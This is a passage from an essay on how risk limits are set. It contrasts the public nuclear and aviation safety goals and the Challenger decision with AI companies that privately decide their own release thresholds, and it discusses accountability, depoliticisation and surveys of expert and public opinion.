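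Ten weeks later, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the reactor's fuel melted. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts how the accident restored the reputation of risk assessment, because Rasmussen's team had foreseen the importance of small leaks and operator error. The accident gave less support to the team's main estimate of 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors of this general type had run for only about 700 reactor-years by then, according to Weinberg. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt so early was about 3.5%, but at a rate of 1 in 2,000 it was about 30%. A single accident can't settle which figure was right, and the Three Mile Island reactor differed from those the team had studied.

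### A tenth of one per cent

A better estimate would not have settled how much risk was too much. American law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it, and regulators had licensed reactors for decades without stating how much risk remained. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly.

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes setting safety criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". The NRC's advisory committee made the first formal proposal in 1980. The proposal gave extra weight to rare accidents that would kill many people at once, and suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent a later death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent an early death. Because these figures were explicit, people who thought both deaths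 should count equally could see what they disagreed with.

The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted the final goals in 1986. Two of them contain the same percentage:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
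- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Rasmussen's team had estimated an American's chance of dying in an accident of any kind at about 1 in 1,600 a year, so the first goal allows a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million a year. In the 1980s, cancer killed about 2 in every 1,000 Americans each year. Among 100,000 people living within ten miles of a plant, that would be about 200 deaths a year, and the second goal allows one more death every five years.

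No experiment could show that 0.1% was the right percentage. Many people in the industry wanted 1%, which in the same example would allow two extra deaths a year. The commission chose the lower figure so that people living near a plant would have "no special concern" about it, but added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The limit was a judgement about how much extra danger neighbours should have to accept, and the commission published it as one. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), a short news item, reported the cancer goal in one sentence that any reader could understand and dispute.

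The details also involved choices. The 1982 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of the plant rather than ten. If people are evenly spread, the larger circle contains 25 times as many people, so the risk per person from cancers close to the plant would look up to 25 times smaller. The trial version also included a limit of 1 core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The commission left that limit out of the final statement, although operating experience could have tested it sooner than the other figures.

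The commission's two numerical goals cover only deaths. In 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The accident would look minor if judged only by prompt deaths from radiation. In 1980 the NRC's advisers had raised the possible loss of farmland and water supplies, but they proposed no limit on it.

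The commissioners, whom the president appoints, consulted the public but made the final decision themselves. They also made the goals a guide for judging regulations, so a plant that misses a goal does not automatically lose its licence.

### Britain's two limits

Britain's limits on nuclear risk came out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. In 1986 the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could respond. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after publishing all the comments it had received. HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerable risk "are not matters for experts alone", but also for the people who bear the risk.

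HSE chose two limits for the yearly risk of death that a large industrial plant could pose to any member of the public. It would not tolerate a risk above 1 in 10,000. It considered a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable and saw no need for further spending to reduce it. Between the two limits, the operator had to reduce the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, taking account of the cost.

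The unit is easy to get wrong. Koessler and colleagues give these figures "per plant-year". The current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the same two numbers in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) as targets for one person's yearly risk of death from all possible accidents on a site, so two reactors on the same site must share a single allowance.

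HSE explained how it arrived at the numbers. It found that 1 in 1,000 a year was about the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It thought the public should face at most a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000, which it noted was also the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower figure was about the risk of being electrocuted at home, which HSE said does not worry people or change their behaviour. The workers' risk and the electrocution risk are statistics, but the choice of a tenth for the public is a value judgement. Weinberg said that a similar safety factor of ten in radiation protection "cannot be adjudicated on scientific grounds".

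### Can behaviour show what people accept?

The American and British limits are based on comparisons with risks people already live with. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, had tried to turn such comparisons into a general method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr assumed that society had roughly balanced the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error. If so, accident statistics and spending would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit.

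Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit as the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them, such as electricity generation. He also estimated that acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much.

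This method has the advantage of using what people do rather than what they say. But a family may live beside a chemical works because it can't afford to move, or because nobody has told it about the danger. Both cases would count as acceptance in the statistics. The statistics also describe past choices, so a method that copies them will preserve any unfairness in those choices.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what level of risk they would accept. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and their spouses. They rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, vaccination and nuclear power, and said how much safer each would need to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics,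 such as whether people take it voluntarily, how new it is and how much people dread it.

The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, and the risks they saw in an activity had little relation to its benefits, so Starr's assumption that the two were balanced looked wrong, at least for this group. But they thought it acceptable for more beneficial activities to be riskier, which supports part of Starr's account. The nine characteristics reduced to two broad ones, roughly how unfamiliar a risk is and how dreadful its consequences are, and these helped predict how much risk the participants would accept.

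Seventy-six people from one civic group can't represent a country, and people answering a questionnaire can ask for more safety without having to pay for it. A larger survey could fix the first problem, and questions about higher electricity bills might help with the second. Even then, a majority might accept a reactor that would be built beside somebody else's town. Surveys and statistics can show a regulator what people accept, but the regulator still has to decide whose acceptance counts.

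### One in a billion flight-hours

America's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours looks almost impossibly strict. The figure comes from the crash record. Guidance from Europe's aviation regulator, which uses the same number, explains the reasoning in three steps:

1. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. That makes one in ten million flight-hours.
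2. New aircraft should be no worse than that.
3. If an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, each may happen at most once in a billion flight-hours.

The first step draws on history. The second is a fairly modest value judgement, since it requires only that new aircraft be no more dangerous than old ones. If people fly ten times as much at the same crash rate, there will be ten times as many crashes. The third is a convenience that lets engineers work on one system at a time without waiting for a calculation covering the whole aircraft. The guidance itself calls the figure of 100 arbitrary.

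Aviation safety targets are easier to check against experience because people fly so much. To be 95% confident that system failures cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight-hours, regulators need about 30 million hours without one. The world's airliners fly that in less than a year. Confirming Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years in the same way would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 150 years for 400 reactors.

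Weinberg hoped that operating experience would eventually show whether the reactor estimates were right too, and he calculated how much confidence each year without a core melt would add. Reactors of the Three Mile Island type ran without another core melt until 2011. Then three melted at Fukushima within days of each other, because the same tsunami had knocked out their backup power.

An AI company's estimate is even harder to check. In the invented example, analysts said a new model would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack from 4% to 5%. It would take thousands of years of counting attacks to tell those rates apart, but the company would replace the model within months.

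Even aviation's record can't directly test every part of the standard. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 333 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers therefore still estimate the risk from a single system by multiplying failure rates, as reactor analysts do, and only large mistakes in those estimates show up in the record.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. Boeing had classified this kind of failure as less serious than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds. That classification was mistaken, and it meant that the strict, public limit of one in a billion for catastrophic failures did not apply and so did not protect the passengers. Regulators around the world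 grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped past them.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. Gas had leaked past the seals most severely on the coldest previous launch, but it had also leaked on a warm day, so the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to discuss it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", according to the presidential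 commission that investigated the accident. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections.

This is the opposite of treating a value judgement as a finding. Whether the seals would work in the cold was a technical question, and managers who wanted to launch overruled the people best placed to answer it. Thiokol then sent NASA a one-page recommendation that gave its reasons under the words "engineering assessment", so the managers also presented their own decision as technical.

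Managers also reversed the burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that engineers usually had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was unsafe. There was so little data on cold launches that whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, asked people at NASA to estimate the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle, and reported their answers in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. When he asked about the main engines alone, NASA's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300,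 the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

These estimates were answers to one investigator's questions after a disaster, not a careful survey, but they can be compared with flight records. A range safety official had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

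The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on NASA's records and interviews. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that engineers had also helped to make the seals' faults seem normal. She disputed the explanation that reckless managers had ignored the engineers.

The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They tested how much erosion a seal could survive, found that the damage was well below that limit, and classed it as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they repeated the analysis and accepted more damage. Each shuttle had come back safely, which seemed to confirm the previous decision. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

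After hot gas eroded a space shuttle seal by a third of its radius, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor describes how much more load a part can take than it was designed for, and the design allowed for no erosion. The damage showed that engineers did not understand how the joint behaved, so they could not know that the erosion would stop at a third next time.

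Vaughan's account is better at explaining the years before the launch than at excusing the final evening. The engineers had accepted the earlier damage, but on 27 January they objected and managers overrode them. The account also suggests how a threshold can move without anyone deciding to move it. NASA had no published limit on the risk to the crew that would have made anyone stop and compare the actual risk with it. An AI company could let its threshold move in the same way if it cleared one model with a slightly worrying result, saw no harm follow, and then cleared a slightly worse one.

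### How outsiders could challenge the limits

When a safety limit is a public number, critics can propose a different one. At a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, the barrister Michael Barnes suggested that its neighbours should face a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit. Barnes did not need to find an error in anyone's calculations to persuade HSE, which kept its limit for industry in general but adopted his figure as its benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

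Numbers are easier to challenge when a legal body has to answer for them. Lewis's review took place because Morris Udall, chair of the congressional committee that dealt with nuclear power, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC depended on Congress for its money and powers, so it could hardly ignore him. The review led the NRC to withdraw its endorsement of the study's summary.

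Critics also need to know about failures. Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes were public, and investigators could compare them with what engineers had predicted. NASA also answered to Congress and had a growing record of damaged seals, but few outsiders understood what that record meant before the Challenger accident. Even its crew had not heard how serious the problem was.

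## What does technical framing do to democratic accountability?

Michael Barnes could argue for a stricter limit on nuclear risk because the Health and Safety Executive had published its own limit and a public inquiry gave him a place to object to it. The Challenger crew had no published limit and no such hearing. Most people affected by an AI release also lack both, partly because experts frame the decision as technical.

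### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens proposes defining accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency or a company, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything people like in an institution, from openness to courtesy.

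This definition excludes several things that resemble accountability. A company that publishes a 244-page model card is being transparent and gives a forum information to use, but it need not answer questions about the card. Asking the public for its views before a decision is consultation, whereas accountability mostly comes afterwards. If the actor cannot face consequences, Bovens calls the exchange "non-committal provision of information".

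The consequences can include a fine, a resignation, a veto or humiliation on television, and they can come from a different body than the one that asked the questions. An ombudsman usually can't enforce a finding, for example, but a parliament can act on it. Similarly, METR's staff at Anthropic can publish criticism but can't stop a release, so their work holds the company to account only if somebody with power acts on it.

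AI companies do answer to investors, regulators and courts in some ways. Investors can sue over a false prospectus, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. A court could find a company negligent, though normally only after somebody has been hurt and has sued. None of them has the job of deciding in advance how much risk a release may impose on the public.

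### How technical framing weakens each part

In the invented example, the company's managers accepted a one-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, while the hospital administrator would have accepted only half that increase.

People rarely demand a justification for a decision they don't know about. If the company announces that "the model is below the threshold", the administrator has no reason to ask who accepted the extra risk on the hospital's behalf, because the company has reported a measurement without mentioning that anyone made that choice.

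Suppose the administrator finds out anyway, and objects that hospitals would bear much of the risk and get little of the benefit. The engineers can reply that the test is sound, and ask which of its 100 programs was badly chosen. To press the objection, the administrator has to hire a security specialist and restate a complaint about fairness as one about test design. That complaint may well fail, because the test may be sound.

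Now suppose the attack happens. An inquiry asks whether the engineers ran the tests properly. The engineers take the blame if they didn't; otherwise, the attack looks like bad luck. Either way, nobody asks the managers why one percentage point was acceptable. The attack doesn't discredit their estimate, since there was a 4% chance of one that year even without the model. A commentary from LSE describes a similar effect in British government, where citizens become disillusioned because they can't tell who is responsible for anything when ministers hand decisions to separate agencies.

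Candour alone would not fix this. When Altman said that the world should accept some bad things, everyone could see the value judgement, but people who rejected it had no forum in which he had to defend it. The lack of such a forum, rather than technical framing, is probably the main reason that AI companies are hard to hold to account. But framing makes that lack harder to notice, and it can also weaken a forum that does exist. The EPA had to answer to Congress and the courts in 1997, and Browner still called the ozone limit a question of science.

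### Taking a choice out of politics

Political scientists call one version of this process *depoliticisation*: moving a contestable choice somewhere, or putting it in a form, where the people affected can no longer challenge it. Peter Burnham developed the idea in a 2001 study of Tony Blair's British government. One of his main examples was the 1997 decision to let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers still shaped economic policy, but they no longer made unpopular decisions to raise rates themselves.

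Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller argued in 2006 that politicians can distance themselves from responsibility for a decision in three ways. They can hand the decision to a separate body, tie themselves to a rule, or persuade people that there is no real alternative. AI companies have close equivalents in safety advisory groups, thresholds fixed in advance, and the argument that rivals would build the same model anyway.

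Burnham, Flinders and Buller were writing mainly about ministers. Wood, in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, argues that the media, interest groups and ordinary people can also depoliticise an issue, for example by talking about it as fate. An issue can be in the news every day and still be depoliticised if everyone discusses only one option or assumes that nobody can do anything about it. Talk of an unstoppable AI race can have this effect even when the speaker is warning against the race.

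Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, apply the theory to the histories of ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. None of these involves a release decision or a safety threshold, but the ad-blocker case clearly shows how a choice can become a specification.

Volunteers used to decide what ad blockers should block, through a public list called EasyList. Anyone who disagreed could argue for a change or copy the list and edit it. In 2017 an industry coalition that included Google published standards for unacceptable advertisements, and Google's Chrome browser later enforced them for all its users. In 2019 Google also announced a redesign that restricted what blocking extensions could do in Chrome. It cited security and performance, which are genuine engineering concerns, but Google sells advertising, and the redesign also affected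 how far people could block advertisements in their own browsers. Like the hospital administrator, anyone who contests such a standard "must first show that a choice was made at all", as Gamba and colleagues write.

Spam filtering improved while people lost their say in it. Early blocklists had fairly open criteria and a way to appeal. Large email providers replaced them with private systems that catch far more spam but give senders no reason when a message fails to arrive. An AI company's safety filters could likewise improve every year while people outside the company had no way to dispute what the filters blocked or let through.

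Gamba and colleagues find that people kept the ability to challenge choices presented as technical when they could observe what they needed without the company's help, had infrastructure the company didn't control, and had a formal route for objections. Release decisions at the leading companies do badly on all three conditions. Publishing a model's weights would largely meet the first two, but it is also the only kind of release a company can never reverse, so the release that is easiest to challenge may also be the most dangerous.

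The paper also describes European rules that forced investment firms to be more open about how they assess customers' appetite for risk. The firms then exercised their discretion in the wording of questionnaires and the choice of default funds instead. A government that imposed the administrator's limit of half a percentage point on the invented company would face the same problem, because the company would still choose the 100 programs.

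The researchers selected and interpreted these four histories, and they accept that the spam case can't show whether better filtering required the loss of public control. "Depoliticisation" is also a slightly awkward term for AI releases. The ministers Burnham described gave away a decision that voters had been able to blame them for. Release decisions, like recommendation systems, began inside companies, so there was no earlier public control to remove.

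### Why experts make poor guardians

Nuclear weapons seem like the strongest case for leaving a decision to specialists, since the subject is technical and a mistake could kill millions. The political scientist Robert Dahl chose them for that reason when he asked, in a lecture in Chile (*Las armas nucleares*, 1985), whether a country should hand such decisions to *guardians*, Plato's idea of rulers who are wiser and better than everyone else.

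Dahl thought guardians would need to know which ends are right, know how to achieve them, and reliably put the public's interest before their own. Nuclear strategists met at most the second requirement. Whether it is permissible to risk a nuclear war to deter one is a moral question, and so is whether to fire back after an attack has destroyed one's own cities. Dahl saw no reason to think that strategists answered such questions better than other people, and suspected that their training might dull their moral sense.

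Their technical record also fell short of their confidence. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics relying on little more than common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of a missile attack had no reliable backup power.

Dahl's argument about risk is the most useful one for AI. He imagined two strategies. One makes war less likely, but a war would kill nearly everyone in the country. The other makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 20% under the second, the expected loss is 5% of the population in both cases (5% × 100% and 20% × 25%). Experts may be able to supply those percentages, but their expertise can't determine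 whether losing a whole country is more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of it.

Experts can't be relied on to be consistent. Dahl cites a problem devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When the same programmes are described by how many people die, most choose the second, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as others. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of tests. A safety committee might react differently if it read that Astra did not refuse 8.5% of them.

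Dahl did not object to delegating authority, because people who delegate a decision can take it back. Guardians would hold power permanently, and their subjects could recover it only by revolution. A legislature could overrule AI companies, so they are not guardians in that sense. But nobody delegated decisions about release and safety thresholds to them, and a law can't undo some of what they do, such as publishing a model's weights.

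### The case for leaving the choice to experts

Defenders of expert decision-making have better arguments than Plato's. One is that facts and values are so entangled in these decisions that a person who can't follow the tests can't sensibly set the limit. The people who build the models at least know what a limit would sacrifice, while a legislator who has never seen a hacking evaluation might demand "no added risk", which would rule out every useful model and much ordinary software.

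That is a good reason to involve experts but a weaker reason to let them decide alone, because they can usually explain the choice in terms that others can judge. The American cancer goal for nuclear plants fits in one sentence, and the Cambridge review board learned enough about recombinant DNA research in five months to set conditions on it. Both cases depended on experts explaining what was at stake, which an expert who presents the whole decision as technical doesn't do.

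Speed is a more serious problem. A company may have hours to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving model, while the NRC took six years to get from its advisers' first proposal to its final safety goals. Dahl himself conceded something similar in 1953, when he and his co-authors were worried about urgency and secrecy. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes him as writing that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy".

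But the limit can be set more slowly than the test. HSE's two limits on nuclear risk have been in use for more than thirty years, and engineers can apply them to a new reactor without reopening the argument. A defender could answer that HSE knew roughly what a reactor accident looks like, whereas an AI model's next dangerous ability may be something no legislature has imagined. In that case the company will have to act first, but it can still explain itself afterwards to people who can penalise it, which is what Bovens means by accountability.

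Companies are right to withhold a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen, because it could help somebody else make one. They can still publish the limit itself, since telling people that a company will accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic doesn't help an attacker. Officials with security clearance can check the rest, as they do with intelligence agencies, but the public then has to trust those officials, and secrecy hides mistakes. Dahl quotes the officer who looked after the American president's briefcase of nuclear codes from Johnson's presidency to Carter's. As far as the officer knew, no president in that time had received an update on the briefcase's contents, although they changed constantly.

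The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known argument that the public misjudges risk. His *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes an experiment in which people said they would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay less than 50% more to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely, apparently because they were thinking about the shock and not the odds. Governments that respond to such fears can spend a fortune on vivid dangers and neglect less dramatic ones that kill more people. Sunstein wants experts and cost-benefit analysis to restrain these reactions, though within a democratic government.

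Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that much of what Sunstein counts as error is disagreement about values. A person who minds a risk more when a company imposes it than when they choose it themselves has not miscalculated. Both sides seem partly right. The people in the shock experiment would probably want to correct their answers if somebody pointed out the odds, but the hospital administrator knows the odds and still thinks half a percentage point is enough. The obvious way to help people who neglect probabilities is to tell them the probabilities, which a company doesn't do when it says only that a model is below the threshold.

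Elected officials have interests too. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that in the autumn of 2026 President Trump warned AI companies they could face prosecution and regulatory action for slowing down. An FTC official said that America "absolutely" needed to win the race to superintelligence. Moving decisions about pace from the companies to the elected president at that moment would probably have meant less caution, which is awkward for the companies' critics.

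Democratic accountability gives people a way to find out who made a bad decision and to replace them or overturn it. It doesn't guarantee safer decisions, and critics should admit that this is a real drawback of democratic control. Sharma and Monalisa write in The Indian Express that people can vote out a government and challenge a law, but they can't see into the organisations where AI companies make their most consequential decisions and have little influence over them.

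Democracies already let unelected experts make important choices, with central banks the usual example. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter. Members of Parliament question the governor, and Parliament could change the law. Burnham's own example of depoliticisation therefore fits Bovens's definition of accountability fairly well, which suggests that distance from ministers does not by itself weaken accountability.

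Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, defends this kind of independence in *Unelected Power* (2018), but only where the legislature has set a clear objective and kept the big choices about values for itself. AI companies have no such mandate. Like a central bank that picked its own inflation target, they write their own objective, and they also choose the test and decide whether they have passed. Their shareholders can profit when the objective is lenient.

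### What experts say about who should decide

The experts themselves don't want AI companies to have this power. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people from universities, government, business and civil society in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for who should set thresholds and who should have some input.

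| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should have input | 1.43 |
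| AI companies should have input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should have input | 1.04 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |

The statement describing present practice, in which companies set thresholds alone, got the lowest rating in the survey. Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). Notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold got 1.33 from respondents outside the private sector but 0.5 from those within it.

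However, the experts ranked the public last of the six groups that might have input, below the companies, and some warned that its members often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. They were neutral about Starr's idea of inferring acceptable risk from what people do in everyday life (−0.02), and only mildly in favour of relying on expert opinion (0.63).

The sample limits what anyone can conclude from the survey. Most of the invitations went to a network of specialists who advise the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and nearly half the respondents who said where they lived were in the United States or Britain. The detailed questions about thresholds may also have implied that thresholds are a good idea, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge.

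They also ran a public consultation, but its results don't represent public opinion. Only 45 people responded, after seeing it on a policy website, on LinkedIn or by email, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Twelve respondents stressed the importance of expert assessment, and eight stressed the importance of public consultation.

### What the public says

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared experts with the public more carefully. Its April 2025 report drew on surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

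Although the public is much more anxious about AI than the experts are, voters might not overrule the experts if given the chance, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers about control. When Pew asked whether they worried more that government would regulate AI too little or too much, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts chose too little. Majorities of both also had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, or in the government to regulate it effectively. People who disagree about what AI will do can evidently agree that companies need closer oversight, while doubting that the government can provide it.

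Austin cites two polls from 2026 that support the same conclusion. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

These are large majorities, and a politician who ignored them would need a good reason. But they are very weak evidence of support for any particular threshold. The managers of the invented company and the hospital administrator could all belong to the 86%, since they all want a safety standard and disagree only about whether it should allow one percentage point or half of one. The question didn't specify the size of the slowdown, and a person who would accept six weeks might not accept ten years. The 63% is even harder to interpret,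 because someone who simply objects to a data centre near their town could favour a pause that includes construction.

A pollster could ask about a specific risk limit, but most people would never have thought about the question and would probably have heard no arguments about it. They could also ask for more safety without giving anything up for it, as the League of Women Voters members could in 1978.

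Some experimental evidence helps explain why a decision-maker might prefer to hide the choice. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving one child's life or on the hospital's other needs. People condemned the administrator who chose the hospital. They also thought worse of one who saved the child after long reflection than of one who did so immediately, as if merely weighing a life against money were shameful. An executive who admits to accepting a certain number of cyberattacks in return for better software can expect a similar reaction.

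Presenting a release as a technical finding might therefore make people more willing to accept it. Their acceptance wouldn't show that the decision was more legitimate, since they might accept it only because they hadn't noticed the trade-off. In another experiment, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2012) varied how Swedish school classes reached decisions, and found that pupils' own involvement did most to make them regard the result as legitimate. Neither experiment concerned AI or compared people's reactions to the same decision when described as a finding and as a choice.

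### The critics of 2026 and the companies' answers

By autumn 2026, newspapers outside the AI world were carrying the complaint that private companies were deciding society's risks. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, welcomed Amodei's call to slow down but not the idea of the industry supervising itself. She argued that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones assessing its risks "and deciding how much risk our societies should accept". She also asked who would select the supposedly independent evaluators that Amodei wanted to place inside the companies.

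Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa argued afterwards that the public shouldn't have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something is wrong. Such disclosures depend on chance, unlike information that a company is required to give.

Austin blamed the government as much as the companies. In late September, the heads of the leading companies met Trump in Washington and signed a voluntary but "morally binding" accord that lets them meet regularly to set safety standards. No legislature voted on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also planning a joint standards body. They said they had modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objected that the stockbrokers' body works only because a federal agency oversees it,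 and that the AI companies' version would have no such oversight.

Anthropic's calls for regulation count in its favour, since a company that wanted to keep release and safety-threshold decisions for itself would be unlikely to ask for a law. Critics such as Ramos suspect that voluntary schemes are meant to prevent stricter rules, but Ramos offers no direct evidence of that motive.

OpenAI is right that safety work starts inside the companies, as far as the engineering goes. Altman's case for wide access also only partly answers the concern about democratic accountability, because access gives users more say over how they use AI but gives no say to people who never use it.

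The companies also face obstacles to acting together. According to Austin, they have called antitrust law the biggest barrier to coordinating on safety, and they also had the president's threats to consider. But Bovens notes that an actor can voluntarily take on a duty to explain itself. Any one of these companies could, on its own, publish the risk limit behind its last release and answer questions about it in public, though its lawyers might advise against it.

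## What arrangements keep the findings apart from the value choice?

A company that voluntarily publishes its risk limit can stop publishing it as soon as its lawyers object. Reformers have proposed more durable arrangements, in which specialists report their findings and someone else can see, question or make the value judgement. Companies and governments have tried some of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who measures | Who sets the acceptable level | Who can challenge it |
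|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that courts check | The agency | The agency | Anyone able to sue |
| Current AI laws | The company | The company | Regulators, mostly over whether it followed its own framework |
| Outside evaluators | The company and the evaluators | The company | The evaluators, within limits on what they can publish |
| Agreements among companies | The companies and auditors they choose | The companies | Nobody with power to overrule them |
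| Public deliberation | Experts who brief the participants | The participants, if their decision is binding | Depends on who set up the process |

AI companies already work with laws, evaluators and agreements of these kinds, and so far they still set the limit themselves.

### Labels that a court can check

Wagner wanted to end the science charade by making agencies label their decisions. An agency would list every question that research could not settle, the answer it picked and the reason. Congress would amend the law on how agencies make rules, so that judges could strike down a rule unless the agency had clearly identified the facts and policy judgements behind it. Once satisfied with the labels, the judges would defer to the agency on the substance.

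The promise of deference would give agencies a reason to be candid. The benzene regulators admitted how little they knew and lost in court, but under Wagner's amendment their admission would have helped them. Industry and environmental groups would look for missing labels, because finding one could win a case without having to prove that the agency's choice was unreasonable.

The hypothetical AI company could label the parts of its decision in the same way. It would mark the score as a finding, the added risk as an untestable estimate, and the choice of programs and the one-point limit as judgements. The hospital administrator could then object to the limit without hiring a security specialist.

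Judges may not be able to check such labels. Wagner quotes one appeals judge who admitted not knowing enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to say whether an agency's statistics were valid. Wagner replies that a judge would only have to recognise which questions the statistics left open. The same few dozen questions come up in most cancer assessments, and the National Research Council had already listed many of them. Congress could also send every case to one court in Washington, where eleven judges could take a course.

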